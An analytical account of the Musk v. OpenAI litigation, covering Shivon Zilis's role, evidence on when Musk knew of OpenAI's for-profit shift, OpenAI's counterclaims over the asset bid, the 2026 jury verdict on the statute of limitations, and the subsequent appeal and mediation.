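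On April 23, after another conversation with Altman, she wrote that investors would get equity with a fixed maximum return through a "rather unique subsidiary structure". Altman wanted to close a first round within four to six weeks, with most of the money coming from "Reid". This was almost certainly the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whom OpenAI later named as an investor. She also reported that OpenAI's progress at Dota 2 had made some of its staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

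Altman was Zilis's source for the financing plans, and in both emails she told Musk that Altman wanted to explain them himself, so neither email seems to have been a leak. Altman also sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter on April 2 and a draft of the announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, copying Zilis both times.

Zilis also let Musk, who had left OpenAI, help decide what her role there should be, which is harder to reconcile with her being a neutral liaison. In March, after Altman had told her that he was fine with her joining the board, she wrote to Musk that it was probably best to stay an "ambiguous advisor" for now, "but let me know if you feel differently". In April she told him that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Neuralink and Tesla, and offered to move some back to "OpenAI oversight" if he preferred.

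### On OpenAI's board

Zilis testified that Altman invited her onto the board and that she accepted because few people were interested in pursuing AGI for humanity's benefit. She joined in 2020. Musk's lawyers said she joined in March 2019, but she is not among the eight nonprofit directors named in the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk that month.

Altman knew that Zilis worked for Musk, and in 2018 he and Zilis had discussed her stepping down if she developed a conflict of interest. In late 2020, Musk offered to be a sperm donor for her, and she had twins by IVF in 2021. She had agreed to keep his paternity confidential and did not tell the board.

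OpenAI found out in July 2022 that Musk was the father of Zilis's children. Business Insider told Zilis that it was about to report this, and she testified that she called her own father first and Altman next. Brockman testified that he learned of it from news reports, and that when he asked Zilis, she told him that she had used IVF and that the relationship was "entirely platonic". Other directors wanted to remove her, but he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said.

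At trial Zilis described a romantic "one-off" with Musk early in their acquaintance, before they became friends and colleagues. The word "platonic" may have been accurate for 2022, but it left out that earlier encounter. More seriously, the other directors did not know about her conflict of interest for months, so they could not judge it. They knew by the time she voted on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, and had chosen to keep her on the board.

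She voted for that agreement, which also gave Microsoft greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, and she had approved an earlier Microsoft deal in 2021. Musk told the jury that his co-founders "stole the charity" when they made the 2023 agreement. Zilis said her view of OpenAI changed after Musk criticized the investment and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped restore Altman, whom the board had fired in November 2023. She said the protections for the mission had been "ripped out or lost its teeth". Her change of view explains why she later joined the lawsuit, but she had left the board by November, so it is not evidence that she saw a betrayal when she voted.

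Altman valued Zilis's connection to Musk, which OpenAI's lawyers later held against her, because it helped him manage Musk. OpenAI says she helped its leaders "navigate Elon's moods" when he lashed out. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk about how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. He also asked Zilis, "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon?" Tech Emails lists that message among the trial exhibits.

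Zilis considered Altman a friend but told the jury that she had come to doubt his candor. She said OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board first. She was also uneasy about a proposed deal to buy large amounts of power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. She called the deal a "major bet on a speculative technology". The two men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, and Brockman testified that the agreement was non-binding. Zilis's testimony supported Musk's portrayal of Altman but had little to do with Musk's donations.

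### Why she resigned

Zilis left the board in 2023. Musk's lawyers dated her departure to March, the same month OpenAI says Musk started his rival company, xAI. In her deposition, Zilis said Altman had called and told her he had heard Musk was starting a competitor. She answered that if it was true, "this is the time to resign".

Zilis gave a friend a similar reason, texting that she had to leave OpenAI's board because news of Musk's project had "become well-known". She wrote that there was "nothing to be done" because the father of her children was starting a competitor and was going to recruit from OpenAI. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she was "bummed" to leave because the board had been "a nice way to maintain contribution while raising kids".

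OpenAI alleged that Zilis knew of Musk's plans before the public did and stayed on the board anyway. The texts are consistent with that. Her phrase "has become well-known" suggests that she had the news before it spread, and she also knew that Musk intended to hire from OpenAI. The texts prove that she knew about the rival when she resigned and that she resigned because of it, but they don't show whether she had learned of the rival and the hiring plans days or months earlier.

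### Informant or intermediary

OpenAI's lawyers presented Zilis as Musk's ally inside the organization. Zilis said her aim had been the "maximum possible achievable alignment between the parties". Asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job while she was on the board, she answered, "Certainly not." She also said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him in those years.

Some coverage of the trial does not distinguish Zilis's time as an adviser from her time on the board. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes messages that appeared to show "then-board member" Zilis keeping Musk informed after he left. But her detailed reports on fundraising date from the spring of 2018, about two years before she joined the board. They prove that she kept Musk informed as an adviser, apparently with Altman's cooperation. They make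 it plausible, but do not prove, that she continued as a director, when she would have owed OpenAI a duty of loyalty. Lopatto does not believe that Zilis kept the Microsoft deals from Musk, given how close they were. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on their relationship and her earlier conduct, not on a message about the deals.

The word "covert" fits some of Zilis's conduct better than the rest. OpenAI's leaders knew that she talked to Musk, and often wanted her to, but they did not know in August 2017 that she was aware of the funding freeze, or in 2021 that Musk was the father of her children.

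Eddy repeatedly read from the deposition to show that Zilis had changed her answers. In one example Lopatto described, Zilis told the jury that the "half-breakup" was the context for her 2018 text, but she had not remembered that context when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her in 2025. "Your long-lost memories have been recovered," Eddy said, and the judge sustained an objection to the remark. In Lopatto's other example, Zilis had described Altman's call about the competitor in her deposition but no longer remembered it at trial.

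Witnesses often recall more after rereading old messages to prepare for trial, which could explain why Zilis remembered the "half-breakup". Preparation less easily explains why she would forget the call that prompted her to resign. Lopatto, whose column was openly hostile, thought the recovered memories tended to help Musk, but she also thought Zilis had handled cross-examination better than any previous witness. Zilis generally accepted the documents' contents and offered to "put them in context".

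Zilis's answers about 2017 gave both sides useful evidence. She told Musk's lawyers that the founders never discussed replacing the nonprofit with a for-profit corporation, which supported his claim that he had only considered adding one. Her notes cast doubt on this, because they list one option as "switch to for profit in next couple of weeks (woah fast!)". The phrase could mean creating a company alongside the charity, but "switch" suggests replacing it.

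Eddy then got Zilis to concede that she did not know of any promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or would not set up a for-profit subsidiary. This damaged Musk's case much more than the same answer from Altman or Brockman would have, because Zilis had passed on the assurances of September 2017 and had strong reasons to help Musk.

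## What Musk knew, OpenAI's counterclaims and the verdict, 2018–2026

### The term sheet and the tweet

To bring his claim for breach of charitable trust within the three-year limit, Musk needed the jury to accept that he had not discovered the breach before August 5, 2021. Under the test quoted in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), he also had to have known nothing that would make a reasonable person suspect the harm, and been unable to find it out "with reasonable diligence".

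OpenAI's lawyers began with a four-page term sheet summarizing the main terms for investing in the planned for-profit. Altman sent it to Musk on August 31. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) gives the year as 2017, but *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* and Piedmont Exedra both give 2018. The later date is much more likely because the founders were still arguing in August 2017 over how much of a company Musk would own, and Altman's plan to cap investors' returns only took shape in spring 2018.

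"I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," Musk told the jury. In his deposition he had said several times that he didn't think he had read the four-page document or looked at it closely. Savitt treated this as a contradiction, though the difference is small. Neither answer helped Musk much, because a diligent donor with doubts about OpenAI's direction would have read it. Musk's better defense was what Altman told him about the investment. Subburam quotes Altman as writing that investors would be clear "they should never expect a profit".

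OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, after Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that it offered Musk equity in the new company and he declined. On the day of the announcement, Musk wanted Altman to tell people that Musk had "no financial interest" in the company. He therefore knew by then that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, even if he had skipped parts of the term sheet.

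Savitt asked Musk to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he objected to the plans, and Musk did not name one. He repeated that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, which would explain a lack of objections. He said the same about the investments of 2019 and 2021. According to Piedmont Exedra, he made an exception for caps so high that they allowed unlimited profits.

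That exception caused Musk some difficulty, because Zilis had told him in March 2018 that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times the investment. Under that cap, a company that invested $1 billion could receive $50 billion before the rest went to the nonprofit. If high caps were a warning sign, Musk had that warning more than three years before the deadline.

The most damaging document was one of Musk's own Twitter posts. On September 22, 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, the predecessor of the language model behind ChatGPT. Two days later Musk wrote, "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", then showed him the post. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured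 him that OpenAI was still on mission.

This answer seems inconsistent with his testimony that he stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 because the GPT-3 license had destroyed his trust in Altman. If he had lost that trust in 2020, it is hard to see why Altman's word would have satisfied him for another two years.

Musk testified that his suspicion had grown in three phases. The Verge reported that he did not conclude OpenAI was breaking the deal until around late 2022. Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* reports that the size of Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment convinced him. Musk reasoned that Microsoft would not invest so much unless it expected a large return. His lawyers added that the 2023 deal removed the caps on investors' profits, and that the breach was therefore not complete until then.

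Bloomberg Tax reported that Musk, in his testimony, compared his earlier doubts to "thinking that someone might steal your car", which he said was different from the theft itself. This is a fair legal point, because the deadline for suing does not start to run until there is harm. But his 2020 post described a capture that had already happened. His best available answer to the post was probably that an exclusive license was a smaller wrong than the one he sued over.

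### Musk as a competitor

OpenAI also argued to the jury that Musk sued when he did because he had become a competitor. He incorporated xAI in Nevada as a for-profit public benefit corporation in March 2023 but did not announce it until July 12. Days after incorporating it, he backed a public call for a six-month pause in developing AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI says a pause would have held it back while others, especially Musk, caught up. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that this was his motive but doesn't prove it, since he had worried about dangerous AI for years before he founded xAI.

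A few weeks later, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI. OpenAI says the lawyer presented this as a former donor's concern about Microsoft and never mentioned that Musk was building a competitor "in secret". It also says that when it tried to restrict how the documents could be used, the lawyer threatened that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". Altman had already heard about Musk's project and had called Zilis about it before she left the board. Musk's lawyers say she left in March.

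In his September 2025 deposition, Musk argued that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was safer than ChatGPT, and said that "nobody committed suicide because of Grok", according to PoweredbyAI. Even if that was true at the time, it is weak evidence, because ChatGPT has far more users and would probably generate more reports of harm even if the two products were equally safe. OpenAI's filing cites evidence against xAI, including a 2024 study that gave the company 0 out of 5 for risk management, but the study gave that score because xAI had published so little on the subject, so it doesn't measure how dangerous Grok is.

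At trial Musk also conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," he said, according to Reuters. This did not quite answer the question, because validating a model means checking it, not training it. The admission had no direct bearing on whether OpenAI had breached a trust in Musk's favor, but it helped OpenAI present him as a rival who was using its work while suing it.

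Savitt had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models. He asked why Musk had never set up a nonprofit to develop AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk said. "Why would I create another one?" Piedmont Exedra's reporter thought this was his best moment under cross-examination. The answer was also consistent with his objection to converting an existing charity.

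Gonzalez Rogers kept the wider argument about safety from the jury. She refused to let Musk's lawyer Steven Molo present expert testimony on the risk of human extinction, and said it was ironic that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space".

### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk and xAI on April 9, 2025. Both counts concern Musk's February 2025 offer for OpenAI's assets. Much of the press coverage described them as harassment claims, but neither count is for harassment. OpenAI does accuse Musk of a long campaign of harassment that included the offer, but it uses the rest of the campaign mainly as evidence of motive and as a reason for the court to restrain him in future.

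OpenAI's account of that campaign includes the call for a pause and the demand for documents. In November 2023, on the day OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, Musk shared a letter, purportedly from disgruntled employees, that OpenAI calls a hoax. He withdrew his first lawsuit less than a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI also says he privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data-center venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

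Musk's litigation lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent on behalf of xAI and a group of investors on February 10, 2025, six days after the judge heard Musk's request for an injunction and before she ruled on it. They offered $97.375 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

OpenAI calls the offer a sham for several reasons:

- The letter included no evidence that the group had the money.
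- The group said it had based the price on OpenAI's financial results and "projections", but OpenAI had never given it any projections, and none of the investors had examined the business.
- One of the investors, Ron Baron, said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He also suggested that the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
- Musk's lawyer gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board.
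- OpenAI says the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science-fiction novel *Look to Windward*.

The joke proves very little, since a buyer can pick a silly number and still mean to pay it. Baron's remarks are much better evidence, because he was one of the bidders. OpenAI also cites Axios, which reported that week that Musk's lawyers had said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. This suggests he was using the offer as leverage against the restructuring, but it does not show that he would have refused to buy if the board had accepted. His lawyer announced that the group was prepared to match or exceed any higher bid.

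OpenAI's counterclaims are also in tension with its case at trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, Savitt raised the bid with Musk to imply that Musk would have run the charity's assets as a for-profit business. That argument works only if Musk really wanted to buy the assets, which OpenAI denies in its counterclaims.

The first count is for **unfair competition** under California's Business and Professions Code. A private plaintiff must show that an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice caused it to lose money or property. OpenAI says the bid was unfair because it was meant to weaken a competitor, contrary at least to the spirit of antitrust law, and fraudulent because it misled the public about Musk's intentions. Its claimed losses are advisers' fees for assessing the bid and the time its staff spent on it. It asks for restitution, interest and an injunction against further unfair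 practices. Restitution normally means returning what the other side took, and Musk did not receive those fees, so the injunction is probably the more realistic remedy.

The second count is for **interference with prospective economic advantage**, meaning the wrongful disruption of relationships that would probably have brought someone future business. OpenAI has to prove that it had such relationships, that Musk knew about them, that he intentionally disrupted them by conduct that was wrongful in itself, and that this caused it a loss. It names its relationships with investors, employees and customers, and asks for damages, punitive damages and an injunction. OpenAI relies on its first count to show that the conduct was wrongful in itself, so if the first count fails, the second will probably fail too.

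OpenAI may find it difficult to prove that the bid harmed its investor relations. It alleged in 2025 that the bid had complicated its restructuring and might raise its cost of capital. It completed the restructuring that October, and by the time of the trial it was worth about $850 billion. The bid could still have raised its cost of capital, but OpenAI would need figures to show this.

Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims or postpone them until later in the case. Gonzalez Rogers refused in August 2025, finding OpenAI's allegations legally sufficient to proceed (Sophia, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. She did not find that Musk's bid for OpenAI was a sham or that he had harassed anyone. In the same order she dismissed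 three of Musk's own claims, including the two for racketeering (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025).

The jury did not decide the counterclaims, which were outside the part of the case that Gonzalez Rogers had put on a faster track. Jurors heard about the bid only as material for questioning Musk. OpenAI also presented the jury with a defense called "unclean hands", which can defeat a claim if the plaintiff has behaved badly in the same matter. It based this defense on Musk's efforts to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Even if the jury had accepted the defense, OpenAI would not have won anything on its counterclaims.

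### The verdict

The verdict form had eight questions. The first was whether the statute of limitations barred Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust, and the third was whether it barred his claim for unjust enrichment. If the jurors answered yes to both, they were to skip everything else.

The cut-off for breach of charitable trust was August 5, 2021. Musk added Microsoft to the case three months after suing OpenAI, and the cut-off for the aiding and abetting claim against it was November 2021. Accounts differ on unjust enrichment. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 for all the claims except the one against Microsoft. Finet says the limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which would make the cut-off August 2022. Musk's own date of late 2022 falls after the cut-off in both accounts.

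The jury of six women and three men reached a unanimous decision in less than two hours on May 18, 2026, after 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. They ticked "yes" on both questions and left the rest blank, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*.

The lawyers had already moved on to remedies, which Gonzalez Rogers was hearing without the jury. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. He had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce that there was a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying a brief written ruling would follow.

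She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, because it depended on the breach of trust. The Daily Journal says the jury found for Microsoft on the statute of limitations, but the jurors never answered the questions about Microsoft.

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether anyone had unfairly profited. Finet writes that they concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but the verdict does not establish that. The jurors could have believed he did not know and still ruled against him if they thought a reasonable person in his position would have become suspicious and investigated. They also did not say what should have alerted him. They might have relied on the 2019 announcement, the 2020 post or the term sheet, and different jurors might have relied on different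 ones.

Musk said in a statement that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He was right that the verdict did not clear them of that accusation. But when the alleged theft happened, and when he should have noticed it, were disputed questions of fact. Musk had testified about them at length, and the jury rejected his account.

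Savitt overstated the verdict in the other direction. He told reporters that it was "a substantive" decision and that the jury had found Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, but the jurors had made no finding about why he waited.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". She had twice declined to end the case on this ground before the trial, which makes it less likely that she wanted him to lose on it. In court she had said she was "prepared to dismiss it on the spot" because there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

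### The appeal and the mediator

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some headlines described the appeal as already under way, including The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), but the article reports only that he had announced one.

Musk had announced an appeal but could not file it immediately, because a party normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with the whole case. Molo wanted to go ahead without waiting, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. By May 22 Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to bring an early, or interlocutory, appeal and OpenAI had opposed the request, Savitt told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). The appeal had not yet begun. The judge had suggested that Musk would have a hard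 time winning one because the dispute over timing was factual, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts are much more willing to correct a judge's reading of the law than to reweigh the evidence.

Musk and xAI's antitrust and related claims, which OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss, were still open in the trial court, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. On July 1, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. He can help the parties negotiate a settlement but cannot impose one. The appointment covers the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Under that wording, Proctor could also mediate the claims Musk lost in May, unless Gonzalez Rogers had already entered a final judgment on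 them.
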